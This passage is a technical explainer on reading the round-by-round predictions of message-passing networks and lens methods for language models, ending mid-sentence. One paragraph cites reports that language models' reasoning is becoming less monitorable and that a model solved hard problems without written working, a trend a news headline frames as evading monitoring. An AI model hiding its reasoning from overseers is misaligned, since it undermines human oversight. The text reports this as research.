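# Reading the Intermediate Predictions of Neural Networks That Reason by Message Passing

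## Neural networks that reason in rounds

A message-passing neural network works on a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. Each node holds a list of numbers. The network applies the same operation over many rounds, each time updating every node's list using messages from the node's neighbours. After the last round, a few further trained layers turn the lists into an answer. Researchers have trained such networks on problems normally solved by exact algorithms, including deciding whether a logical formula can be true, counting the ways to make it true, finding shortest routes, and completing Sudokus.

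Because the operation repeats, one can also stop early and apply the final layers to the current contents of the lists to get a provisional answer. The sequence of provisional answers after each repetition can look much like the steps of an algorithm. Abboud, Ceylan and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Learning to Reason*, recorded these answers for a network that estimates how likely a formula is to be true. The estimate rose sharply over the first three repetitions and then fell, roughly as it would if the network first added up the parts of the formula and then corrected for double counting. This pattern alone does not establish that the network works this way.

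The design goes back to 2008. According to *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026), the original graph neural network (the wider family to which message-passing networks belong) applied a single shared update repeatedly until it reached a fixed point, a state that a further repetition leaves unchanged. Later versions ran for a set number of repetitions instead. Very small networks now do well with this design. The paper's own network, with 16,000 trained weights, solves about 99% of the boards in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles.

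### One round, step by step

Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, lie in that order along a single road. Each town is a node, and each stretch of road between neighbouring towns is an edge. Every node starts with a vector built from the input's information about it (for A, perhaps, that the journey begins there). This vector is the node's state, which many papers call an embedding.

A round then goes as follows. Each node computes a message from its state by means of a small trained network, M, and sends it along its edges. Each node adds up the messages that arrive, a step called aggregation. A second trained network, U, combines that total with the node's old state and produces the new one. In symbols, with $h_v^{(t)}$ for the state of node v after t rounds and N(v) for its neighbours:

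$$h_v^{(t+1)} = U\Big(h_v^{(t)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_u^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

Papers also call a round an iteration or a step. A mean or a maximum can replace the sum, but the result must not depend on the order of the messages, since a node's neighbours have no natural order. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives this as the reason sums, means and maximums dominate. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, fit more than 200 architectures into one equation with seven components, which mainly separates where information moves from what moves.

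All nodes of the same type share M and U, so one trained network can run on a graph of any size. Many graph neural networks train separate weights for each layer, but the networks covered here also reuse M and U in every round, so their weights don't fix the number of rounds. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether a formula can be true, with 26 rounds. At test time, it continued to find solutions to harder formulas after hundreds and even thousands of rounds. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) ran two rounds for every variable, so larger problems got more rounds.

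Finally, a set of trained layers called the output head produces the answer. The head varies with the task. Salvatori and colleagues apply one linear map to the final state of each Sudoku cell. NeuroSAT's head gives a number to each node that stands for a variable or its negation, then averages the numbers. The formula-counting network's head reads a single node.

If R is the output head and T the last round, the network's official answer is $R(h^{(T)})$. An intermediate prediction is the same head applied to the states of an earlier round:

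$$\hat{y}^{(t)} = R\big(h^{(t)}\big), \qquad t < T$$

The sequence of predictions over one run is the run's trajectory. People also use "trajectory" for the sequence of states, which is much larger. The training loss for NeuroSAT and the formula-counting network depended only on the prediction after the last round, so training did not directly push the earlier ones to make sense.

### How far information can travel

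Node D cannot respond to anything about A until something about A has reached it. The receptive field of a node is the part of the input that can have influenced its state after a given number of rounds. On the road with four towns, where all nodes update at the same time, it grows like this:

| After round | A's state can depend on | B's | C's | D's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D | C, D |
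| 2 | A, B, C | all four | all four | B, C, D |
| 3 | all four | all four | all four | all four |

In round 1, D gets a message from C, whose state reflects only C's own data. In round 2, D gets another message from C, whose state now also reflects data from B. A's data reach B in round 1, C in round 2 and D in round 3. Moving the start of the journey from A to somewhere off this road therefore doesn't change D's state after two rounds, whatever the weights. *From Message-Passing to Linearized Graph Sequence Models* (2026) gives the general rule that data at distance r need at least r rounds to arrive.

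This helps in reading trajectories because it fixes the earliest round in which a piece of data can affect a prediction. If a prediction changes in round 2, data that could not arrive before round 3 did not cause the change. Data that have arrived may still have no effect, or may be so mixed with other data that the network can no longer use them, because a state of fixed length has to hold information from more and more nodes. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* describes this problem, known as over-squashing, as one of routing information through narrow bottlenecks.

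Counting rounds also takes care, because data can cross two edges in one round of NeuroSAT. One set of nodes updates first, and the other set then reads the updated states. Some designs add a node linked to every other node, or let all nodes attend to all others, so distance on the original graph no longer matters. The formula-counting network has a similar feature, a single node joined to every clause.

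Even for the same puzzle, the distances depend on how the designer draws the graph. Salvatori and colleagues compare two graphs for Sudoku. One connects each cell directly to every other cell in its row, column or block, so on a 9×9 board data can travel between any two cells in at most two rounds. The other adds a node for each row, column and block, and cells communicate only through these nodes, so the longest path takes four rounds. But a row's node receives data from all the cells in that row together, so it can detect, for example, that a digit fits in only one of them. This is much harder for a cell that pools data from its 20 peers without any record of which unit each belongs to. A jump in round 4 could therefore mean different things in the two networks.

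### Three tasks

**Satisfiability.** A variable here is a statement that is either true or false, and a literal is a variable or its negation. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of literals. The question is whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. Take

(x or y) and (not-x or y).

Setting y to true satisfies both clauses, whatever x is, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding a third clause containing only not-y makes it unsatisfiable. NeuroSAT represents the two-clause formula as a graph with four literal nodes (x, not-x, y, not-y) and two clause nodes. One kind of edge connects each literal to each clause that contains it, and a second kind connects each variable to its negation.

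Checking a proposed solution is quick, but no one knows whether an algorithm can always find one, or show that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the formula. This is the P versus NP question. Classical programs still solve more formulas than message-passing networks do. On satisfiable random formulas with up to 256 variables and exactly three literals per clause, Skenderi and colleagues found that NeuroSAT solved 84% and a classical local search solved 99.98%. With four literals per clause, the figures were 48% and 95%. Salvatori and colleagues have since raised the network figures to 96% and 73%, respectively. These networks are therefore worth studying more for what they learn than for their use as solvers.

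**Weighted DNF counting.** A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) turns the structure round: it is an "or" of clauses, each an "and" of literals. Satisfying one is easy, as any clause without a contradiction will do. The hard part is the count. Give each variable a probability of being true, independently of the others; the weighted count is the probability that the whole formula comes out true. Take

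(x and y) or (y and z),

with each variable true half the time. Each clause has probability 1/4, and adding the two gives 1/2. This total is the naive sum. It is too high, because the case where x, y and z are all true satisfies both clauses and enters twice. That case has probability 1/8, so the weighted count is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 3/8. The naive sum can even exceed 1: for the formula "x or y or z" it is 3/2, against a true value of 7/8.

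The correction is a single subtraction for two clauses, but for many clauses it involves overlaps between pairs, then triples, and so on. Exact counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Abboud and colleagues draw such a formula in three layers: literal nodes at the bottom, a node for each clause above them, and one node for the "or" at the top. The output head reads the top node.

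**Shortest paths.** The task is to find the shortest route from a starting node to every other node in a graph whose edges have lengths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps a provisional distance for each node, initially zero for the start and infinity for the others. It repeatedly updates each node's distance to the smaller of its current value and the smallest total obtained by adding a neighbour's distance to the length of the edge between them. For example, each edge of the road A–B–C–D could have length 1, with a direct road of length 5 from A to D.

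| After round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ∞ | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

D's value drops from 5 to 3 in the last round, although A has been its neighbour from the start. The 5 was correct at that stage, because after t rounds the algorithm holds the shortest distance over routes with at most t edges, and the shortest route to D has three.

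Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023) point out in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* that this rule has the same form as the message-passing update. The offer is the message, taking the minimum is the aggregation, and the comparison with the old value is the final combination. Researchers can therefore compare the network with a known algorithm round by round for shortest paths, but for the other two tasks they have to guess which procedure to compare it with.

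### Why look inside the rounds

Many procedures can produce the same correct answer, so we can't identify the procedure from the answer alone. For the small DNF formula above, one way to reach 3/8 is to compute the naive sum, 1/2, and subtract the overlap. Another is to notice that y must be true (probability 1/2) together with at least one of x and z (probability 3/4), and multiply these probabilities without ever computing the naive sum.

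A network could also get close without either. Abboud and colleagues encountered this problem when they generated their training data. In ordinary random formulas, the count depends almost entirely on the number and length of the clauses, so a network could score well while ignoring which variables the clauses share. To block that shortcut, they made about half of their formulas depend heavily on a few variables. A rule of thumb about clause lengths may do as well as a real counting procedure on familiar formulas, but it will fail on formulas with a different make-up, where the real procedure would still work.

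Message-passing networks produce no text between input and answer, so one cannot read their reasoning as one would read a program's code, or ask for their working as one would ask a person. Language models often write out their reasoning, but they depend on it less than they did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved competition mathematics problems in the institute's tests that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

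The trajectory of intermediate predictions is the easiest thing to examine in a message-passing network, because the output head already exists and using it early requires no further training. But the trajectory gives only a narrow view. On a formula with 40 variables and 200 clauses, NeuroSAT carries 280 states of 128 numbers each, close to 36,000 numbers in all, and its output head reduces them to a single number after every round.

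## How to record the prediction after every round

Recording a trajectory takes only a short loop:

```text
load the trained network, freeze its weights, switch off dropout
for each problem p:
    h = initial states of p
    for t = 0, 1, ..., last round:
        if t > 0:
            h = one_round(h, p)
        states[p, t]   = copy(h)            # one vector per node
        per_node[p, t] = node_outputs(h)    # before any averaging over nodes
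        answer[p, t]   = output_head(h)
    store the true answer and the size of p with the record
```

Copying the output after each round matters because every round runs through the same layers. The usual recording tool attaches to a layer and saves its output, so each round overwrites the previous entry. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) warn that in language models that repeat a block of layers, an ordinary recorder keeps only the last repetition and raises no error.

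Dropout, a training aid that zeroes some of the network's numbers at random, would make repeated runs differ if left on during recording. Some networks are also random by design. QuerySAT, the network in *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (Ozolins, Freivalds and colleagues, 2021), takes in noise, so its runs on the same formula differ. For such a network, it helps to fix the random seed and repeat the recording with several seeds.

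Storing more than the final answer is useful because, in NeuroSAT, the numbers for a few literals can change well before the average over all literals does. NeuroSAT's state has about 36,000 numbers per round, or about 930,000 over 26 rounds. That takes 4 megabytes per formula, so the data for a thousand formulas fits on any laptop. Mirjanić and colleagues stored the state of every node at every step for their shortest-path network and combined the nodes only later, for plotting.

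### Frozen head or trained probe

The loop above uses the frozen head, which is the trained output head with its weights unchanged. Its output at each round is the prediction the network would make if it stopped at that round.

The alternative is a probe, a small model trained afterwards to predict some quantity from the states. Each round usually has its own probe. A probe shows what information the states contain, even if the head can't use it. For example, the formula (x and y) or (y and z) has a weighted count of 3/8. After round 3, the frozen head might give 1/2 while a probe on the same states gives 3/8. Either the states already contain the corrected count in a form the head can't decode, or the probe computed the correction itself.

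Researchers who study language models have argued over this choice for years. A transformer, the standard design, passes a vector h through a stack of layers, and a final matrix $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word). In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied $W_U$ to the vectors from earlier layers of GPT-2 and got guesses that closed in on the final one. This method, the logit lens, is a frozen head. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a trained correction for each layer $\ell$:

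$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector. Training adjusts only the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to make the lens's output match the model's final output as closely as possible.

The logit lens needs correcting because layers store information in different formats, and $W_U$ fits only the last layer's. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often the last word the model had read. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some words over others by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, relative to the final output. For comparison, a small model and one about 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. The tuned lens removed most of the logit lens's bias.

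Message-passing networks that reuse their weights in every round are less likely to have a mismatch between early states and the output head, but they can still have one. The head was trained on states from round T, and states from round 2 may have a different mean or magnitude. Comparing the two sets of states is a quick way to check for this before trusting the early predictions.

The lens is trained on the model's output rather than the correct answer because a probe trained on correct answers can learn to work them out itself. For example, a probe with several layers, trained on true counts, might learn to subtract overlaps even if the network never does. Training on the network's own output removes that incentive, and it can still reveal that an earlier prediction was better than the final one. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested language models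 on sequences from an artificial random process whose correct next-token probabilities were known. The tuned lens found predictions in the early and middle layers that were closer to those probabilities than the final output was.

But a probe trained to predict the final answer tends to show it too early. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that when a model has to go through an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip to the final answer. This would be a serious fault in the counting case. A network may really pass through the naive sum, but a probe trained to predict its final estimate would use any early hint of that estimate and could hide the overshoot.

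Comparisons since then don't favour the trained lens across the board:

- *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose the layer at which adding a vector would change a model's output most. The logit lens matched or nearly matched the best layer in four of five kinds of task, the tuned lens in one. In arithmetic the tuned lens was off by two layers, and steering there did nothing useful.
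- In *LatentLens* (2026), which deals with models that also take images, the tuned lens brought little or no gain on the image parts of the input. In one model it helped in early layers and then did 31 to 44 percentage points worse in late ones.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), an exploratory check found that swapping one lens for the other made no significant difference.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a third option, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the trained correction with a matrix computed from the model itself:

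$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

This is the average effect, over a thousand texts, of a small change in layer $\ell$ on the final vector. It is not fitted to the right answer. Wang and Reid found that it carried information across only about two repetitions in Huginn, a language model that repeats four blocks of layers. In Ouro, which repeats its whole stack four times, it failed to carry a test concept from one repetition into the next. It may therefore be of little use in round 2 of a 26-round network.

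The frozen head's predictions should be the main record when the question is what a message-passing network does. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) makes the same choice for language models, to see how close each layer's vector is to one from which the answer can be read directly. A probe's predictions are useful as a second, separately labeled curve on the same plot.

If the states contain nothing useful, the probe with the smallest squared error outputs the average of its targets. Its trajectory then starts at that average and moves towards the answer as information arrives, regardless of what the network's own head predicts.

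In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) saw something similar. With the tuned lens, over 75% of the first-layer guesses in Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. To check whether the lens was causing this, they retrained it with a thousand times fewer updates on the most common token, which still dominated the early guesses. That rules out one artefact, but any lens trained to match the final output should favour common words when the vector holds little context.

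Probes also generalize poorly to states produced under different conditions. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), probes trained on a model's states under one prompt scored 0.77 to 0.83 on states from that prompt (1 is perfect), but 0.16 to 0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt. A probe fitted to round 8 may therefore fail on round 3 even when the information is present, so each round needs its own probe.

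The spacing of the readings also matters. Wang and Reid first fitted lenses to only four of Huginn's sixteen repetitions, and the number of concepts they could read rose steadily with depth, as if content were building up. When they fitted a lens to every repetition, the rise flattened into a plateau, because it had come from later states being closer to the nearest lens.

### Where training applied the loss

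The loss is the error that training reduces. With $\ell$ for the error of one prediction and y for the correct answer, there are two common arrangements:

$$L_{\text{last}} = \ell\big(\hat{y}^{(T)}, y\big) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{every}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(\hat{y}^{(t)}, y\big)$$

NeuroSAT and the formula-counting network use $L_{\text{last}}$, so training changes their early states only through the effect on later ones. The formula-counting network could hold a usable partial count in a form the head can't decode until round 7, so an early output that looks like nonsense is weak evidence that the network hasn't computed anything relevant yet. An early output that closely follows a known quantity, such as the naive sum, deserves attention because the loss doesn't directly train early outputs.

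The best-known example of a loss on every round is the recurrent relational network, which *Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) applies to Sudoku and other tasks. In Sudoku, each cell connects directly to the others in its row, column and block. Every update receives the cell's original content again, so the state doesn't have to store it. After each of the 32 rounds, a single linear layer gives a probability for each digit in each cell, and training compares these probabilities with the solution.

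The researchers also tried a loss on the last round only. That network was harder to train, performed worse and did not learn to converge. QuerySAT also uses a loss on every round, for similar reasons. Ozolins and colleagues say it improves performance and lets the network run for many more rounds than it did in training.

So an early prediction from Palm and colleagues' network is a real attempt at the solution, which makes the trajectory easier to read but limits what it can show. If the formula-counting network were trained this way, an estimate far above the true count in round 3 would add to the loss, so training would push the head towards the best guess available at that point. The network might still compute the naive sum on its way to the answer, but the head would have learned not to output it. Palm and colleagues note that their network could keep a current best guess in a small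 part of each state, unchanged for several rounds, while the rest of the state runs a longer procedure. The predictions could therefore stay flat while the network is still doing a lot of computation.

The size of the head also matters, because a trajectory from a large head reflects the head's own computation as well as that of the rounds. Palm and colleagues tested a version of the network on bAbI, a set of short reading puzzles whose hardest questions require combining three facts. They trained it with three rounds of message passing, but its average error was 0.48% after one round and 0.46% after three. They suggest that the puzzles may contain shortcuts, or that the head, which had several layers in this version, did the remaining reasoning. The linear layer in the Sudoku version can do much less of the reasoning.

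### Which point in a round to read

A round usually has several parts, and the states differ between them. In the formula-counting network of Abboud and colleagues, the order is:

1. Literals send messages to the clauses.
2. Clauses send messages to the "or" node at the top.
3. The "or" node sends a message back to the clauses.
4. Clauses send messages to the literals, which also hear from their negations.

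The head reads only the "or" node, whose state changes only in part 2, so the prediction is the same at any point between one round's part 2 and the next. Timing does matter for a probe on the clause states, because they change in part 1 and again in part 3, through two separately trained updates. A probe fitted on the states after part 1 may be inaccurate on the states after part 3.

The effect can be large in Huginn. After the last repetition, its vectors pass through two more blocks, called the coda, before $W_U$ turns them into words. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn 100 arithmetic questions and read the vectors after every block, once with the logit lens and once with the coda included. With the logit lens, the model's final answer ranked high among the guesses after most blocks but far down after the fourth block of every repetition. With the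 coda, the pattern reversed. From the same fourth-block vector, the logit lens produced "unity" and "friendships", while the coda produced the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2.

A plot of all the blocks in a row would show a strong oscillation with a period of four, which comes from the choice of reading point. Huginn normally passes its vector to the coda after the fourth block, so applying the coda there gives the real intermediate prediction.

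It is safest to read the prediction once per round, at the point where the network would pass its states to the head after the last round. A loss on every round doesn't make the points in between readable. Ouro was trained with a loss at the end of each repetition, and at those points the logit lens agreed with the model's final choice of word up to 92% of the time. Wang and Reid report that agreement was only 71% one block before the end of the last repetition.

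### Scale

The formula-counting network's head outputs the natural logarithm of the count, and the same step on that scale can mean very different things:

| Log-count | Step | Probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 2 | 0.018 to 0.135 | 0.117 |
| −0.2 to −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.819 to 0.905 | 0.086 |

The top step is 20 times as large in logarithms but only about a third larger in probability. Formulas with small counts seem to account for all the movement on a log plot but hardly move on a probability plot, which is the kind Abboud and colleagues used. Either scale is valid, but a claim that the estimate "spikes" should hold on the scale on which the network is supposed to be adding, which for the naive sum is probability.

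The head also can't output an estimate above 1, because its last operation allows only negative logarithms. For "x or y or z", the naive sum is 3/2, but the head can output at most a value just under 1. When the naive sum exceeds 1, you therefore can't use the trajectory to distinguish it from a high guess.

NeuroSAT's average vote has a similar problem because it is a logit, which a sigmoid function turns into a probability. A rise from 0 to 2 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while a rise from 4 to 6 takes it only from 0.982 to 0.998. A large late rise in the vote may therefore barely change the probability.

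### Averaging over runs

If ten runs each jump from 0 to 1, one in each round from 1 to 10, their average is 0.1 after round 1, 0.2 after round 2 and 1 after round 10. A plot of the average rises steadily, which suggests gradual refinement, even though each run changed only once. NeuroSAT's output jumps like this on formulas it solves, so this problem arises in practice.

Aligning the runs by the jump fixes this. Round zero is the first round in which a run's prediction passes 0.5. Averaging the ten runs at each round before and after it gives a clean step. A histogram of the jump rounds belongs next to the plot, because the aligned plot no longer shows when each run jumped.

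Aligning runs by their largest rise produces a sharp rise in the average even when the predictions are merely noisy, because it places every run's largest rise at round zero. One check is to shuffle the round-to-round changes within each run, align the shuffled runs in the same way, and see whether the real step is any sharper. Printing a dozen single runs is a cruder check but often enough.

If runs differ in length and the short ones drop out of the average when they finish, the later part of the curve reflects only the long ones. Mirjanić and colleagues avoided this by keeping only graphs on which the algorithm stopped at the same step.

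The scale also affects averages across formulas. Averaging logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which small values dominate. For two formulas with estimates of 0.01 and 0.81, the geometric mean is 0.09, while the average probability is 0.41.

### Choosing the problems, the rounds and a baseline

Abboud and colleagues recorded 21 test formulas, with counts spaced evenly from 1 down to 0. A spread like this is needed to see whether the early estimate depends on the true answer. But one formula per level is little evidence, and in their test set the count falls as clauses get longer. Formulas with three literals per clause have counts near 1, and those with 13 or more have counts near 0, so an effect of clause length would look like an effect of the count. Recording several formulas at each level, all with the same clause length and number of clauses, would separate the two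 effects.

The sample should include failures. When Mirjanić and colleagues looked at the nodes their shortest-path network got wrong, nearly all had been right at some earlier step, and only about 1% of nodes were never right. The real Bellman–Ford algorithm never changes a correct answer, and successful runs alone could not have shown this difference. Some analyses can have good reasons to leave failures out. Lu and colleagues looked for intermediate results only in 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly, to rule out wrong answers as the reason they found so little. But Huginn got only 19% of the full set of questions right, so a description based on those 67 doesn't cover what it usually does.

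Recording should continue past the number of rounds used in training. If the prediction stays the same in the extra rounds, the network has probably reached something like a fixed point, but if it drifts, the network learned to be right only at a particular round. Palm and colleagues trained their network with 32 rounds and ran it for 64, and the share of the hardest Sudokus it solved rose from 94.1% to 96.6%. QuerySAT, also trained with 32 rounds, solved 72% of one set of test formulas in 32 rounds, 97% in 512 and 99% in 4,096. Huginn's score on school mathematics problems, without written working, levelled off at about 5% after 32 repetitions and did not improve with 256.

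Training a new network with a different number of rounds doesn't show what the original network predicts partway through. Abboud and colleagues trained a network with 2 rounds instead of 8, and the share of test formulas on which the estimate came within 0.02 of the reference fell from 87% to 72%. But the 2-round network learned to give its best estimate after round 2, when the 8-round network still has six rounds to go, so the 8-round network's head may give a different estimate at that point.

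The last predictions to record are those of an untrained network with the same design but random weights, run on the same problems. Repeating one operation can make the output settle, oscillate or grow without limit even without training, so a prediction that settles is not by itself a sign of learning. A random head has an arbitrary scale, so only the shape of its trajectory is worth comparing. Several untrained networks, each with different random weights, are better than one.

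For probes, the baseline is harder to beat. The "or" node adds up one message per clause, so even with random weights its state usually reflects the number of clauses. The number and length of the clauses almost determine the count of an ordinary random formula, so a probe trained on the untrained network's states could predict the count quite well. Only the margin by which a probe on the trained network beats that probe is evidence that the network learned something.

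## Counting solutions: an early overestimate and its correction

Abboud and colleagues call their network for counting a formula's solutions Neural#DNF. They interpret its early overestimate as a naive sum. Judging that interpretation requires knowing what the network could have computed by each round, which depends on exactly how it is wired.

### The network and its training labels

Literal nodes start with their probabilities and nothing else. A small trained network turns the probability p of x into a state of 128 numbers, and does the same with 1 − p for not-x. Every clause node starts with the same learned vector, so its initial state contains nothing about its own clause. The "or" node starts with another learned vector. Each round then updates the states in four parts, where l is a literal, c a clause and s the "or" node:

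$$\hat h_c = L_1\Big(h_c^{(t)},\ \sum_{l \in c} M_{\text{lit}}\big(h_l^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

$$h_s^{(t+1)} = L_2\Big(h_s^{(t)},\ \sum_{c} M_{\text{clause}}\big(\hat h_c\big)\Big)$$

$$h_c^{(t+1)} = L_3\Big(\hat h_c,\ M_{\text{or}}\big(h_s^{(t+1)}\big)\Big)$$

$$h_l^{(t+1)} = L_4\Big(h_l^{(t)},\ \Big[\sum_{c \ni l} M_{\text{clause}}\big(h_c^{(t+1)}\big),\ M_{\text{lit}}\big(h_{\text{not-}l}^{(t)}\big)\Big]\Big)$$

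Each M is a trained message network, and each L is an LSTM, a standard trained unit that combines a new input with an old state. The square bracket in the last line concatenates two incoming vectors. The hat marks a clause state halfway through the round. In the second line, the "or" node reads these halfway states, which already include the current round's messages from the literals, so data can get from the literals to the "or" node within one round.

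A naive sum is easy to compute with this wiring. If each literal sends the logarithm of its probability, the total at a clause node is the logarithm of the clause's probability. The clause node can convert this back and send the result, and the "or" node adds up the results. But a better estimate takes no more work. If each clause of probability $p_c$ sends $\log(1-p_c)$ instead, the "or" node can compute

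$$1 - \prod_c (1 - p_c),$$

which is the exact count when no two clauses have a variable in common. Call this the independence estimate. An early overestimate is therefore not something the wiring forces on the network.

After round 8, the output head turns the state of the "or" node into the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve over the natural logarithm of the count. The mean is the network's estimate. The standard deviation can't serve as a measure of confidence, because the target curve has the same standard deviation for every formula, about 0.049, and under the loss that Abboud and colleagues chose, an output of 0.049 is optimal however wrong the mean is. With the standard deviation at that value, the loss reduces to the squared error of the log-count, so an estimate 10% too high adds the same amount to the loss for a count of 0.001 as for a count of 0.8.

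The published equation for the head contains a sign error. As printed, it would limit the log-count to at most −1 and the count to at most 0.37, yet the network does well on formulas with counts near 1. The standard version of the function has no such limit, so this is almost certainly a misprint. The error is harmless in itself, but it is a reason not to assume that the printed equations match the code.

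The labels for training came from KLM, a sampling algorithm by Karp, Luby and Madras. Given a formula with k clauses, it repeats two steps:

1. Choose a clause at random, in proportion to its probability. Set its variables so that the clause is true, and draw all other variables at random.
2. Choose a clause again, this time with equal chances for all k, and check whether the assignment from step 1 satisfies it. If so, record a success and return to step 1. If not, keep the assignment and repeat this check with a newly chosen clause.

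After T checks and N successes, the estimate is

$$\frac{T}{kN} \sum_c p_c.$$

The sum on the right is the naive sum, and the fraction in front corrects it. An assignment that satisfies s clauses needs k/s checks on average before a success, so the fraction approaches the average of 1/s over the assignments drawn. Step 1 draws an assignment s times as often as it would if only one clause could produce it, and the factor 1/s cancels this repetition.

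KLM thus starts from the same quantity as the network supposedly does. This similarity isn't evidence for the interpretation, because the network was trained on KLM's results, not its steps.

The labels are also slightly noisy. With Abboud and colleagues' settings, KLM makes about 3,200 checks per clause, and its estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 10% of the true count. For a count of 0.5, this allows an error of 0.05, so even a perfect counter could differ from a label by more than 0.02.

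The training set had about 100,000 random formulas (the breakdown by size adds up to 105,000), each with 50 to 5,000 variables and four different sets of variable probabilities. All clauses in a formula had the same length, from 3 to 34 literals, and each formula had a quarter to three quarters as many clauses as variables.

Abboud's doctoral thesis, *Learning and Inference over Relational Data* (2022), gives the most detailed results for the 8-round network. On about 13,000 new formulas of the same kinds, the network came within 0.10 of KLM's estimate in 99.95% of cases. For a formula with 5,000 variables and three literals per clause, it took 0.04 seconds on a graphics processor, while KLM took 271 seconds on an ordinary processor.

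### Twenty-one formulas over eight rounds

Abboud and colleagues plotted the estimates for their 21 test formulas, whose counts run from 1 down to 0, on a colour grid with one row per formula and one column per round. Red marks low estimates and blue marks high ones. All the estimates start low, spike within the first three rounds and then drop, whereas NeuroSAT's output mostly rises. The last rounds refine the estimates.

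To the researchers, the network seems to estimate the naive sum first and then revise it as it better captures the overlaps between clauses. They link the rise to messages from the literals finally reaching the "or" node, and the fall to information about overlaps, which they say can affect the estimate only from round 3 on.

A colour grid shows the shape of a trajectory but not what quantity produces the spike. Identifying that quantity requires comparing each formula's naive sum with its peak estimate, because any other high early guess would give the same colours. A network's output can also overshoot for reasons unrelated to counting.

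The interpretation does make a prediction about the rows of the grid, though. Suppose a formula has many clauses, each improbable and roughly independent of the others. If the naive sum is S, the count is then about $1 - e^{-S}$. The head can't output more than 1, so the closest it can come to showing the naive sum is S or 1, whichever is smaller:

| Naive sum | Capped at 1 | Count | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
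| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.107 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.865 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The overshoot should therefore be large in the middle rows and nearly absent in the top and bottom ones. A large overshoot for a formula with a count near 0 would be evidence against the interpretation, unless the formula's clauses overlap so heavily that the naive sum is sizeable even though the count is tiny.

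### Three formulas with the same naive sum

The gap between the naive sum and the count depends on how the clauses relate to each other. In the three formulas below, every variable is true with probability 0.5, so each clause has probability 0.25 and each formula has a naive sum of 0.75.

| | Formula | Relation between clauses | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3) or (x3 and x4) | neighbours share a literal | 0.5 |
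| B | (x1 and x2) or (not-x1 and x3) or (x1 and not-x2) | no two can be true together | 0.75 |
| C | (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or (x5 and x6) | no variable in common | 0.578 |

Formula A has four variables and so 16 equally likely assignments, of which 8 satisfy it. Five of those satisfy one clause, two satisfy two clauses, and one (all variables true) satisfies all three. The naive sum counts each assignment once per clause it satisfies, for a total of 5 + 4 + 3 = 12, which gives 12/16 instead of 8/16. For this formula, KLM's correction factor would approach 8/12.

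The textbook way to remove the excess is inclusion–exclusion. Let $S_k$ be the sum, over all groups of k clauses, of the probability that every clause in the group is true. $S_1$ is then the naive sum, and for m clauses the count P is

$$P = S_1 - S_2 + S_3 - \dots \pm S_m.$$

In formula A, the two neighbouring pairs of clauses are both true with probability 1/8 each, and the first and last clause with probability 1/16, so $S_2$ is 0.3125. All three are true with probability 1/16, so $S_3$ is 0.0625. Adding one term at a time gives these partial sums:

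| | After $S_1$ | After $S_2$ | After $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.578 |

A and C go below the true count before they reach it. This is an instance of the Bonferroni inequalities, which hold for any formula:

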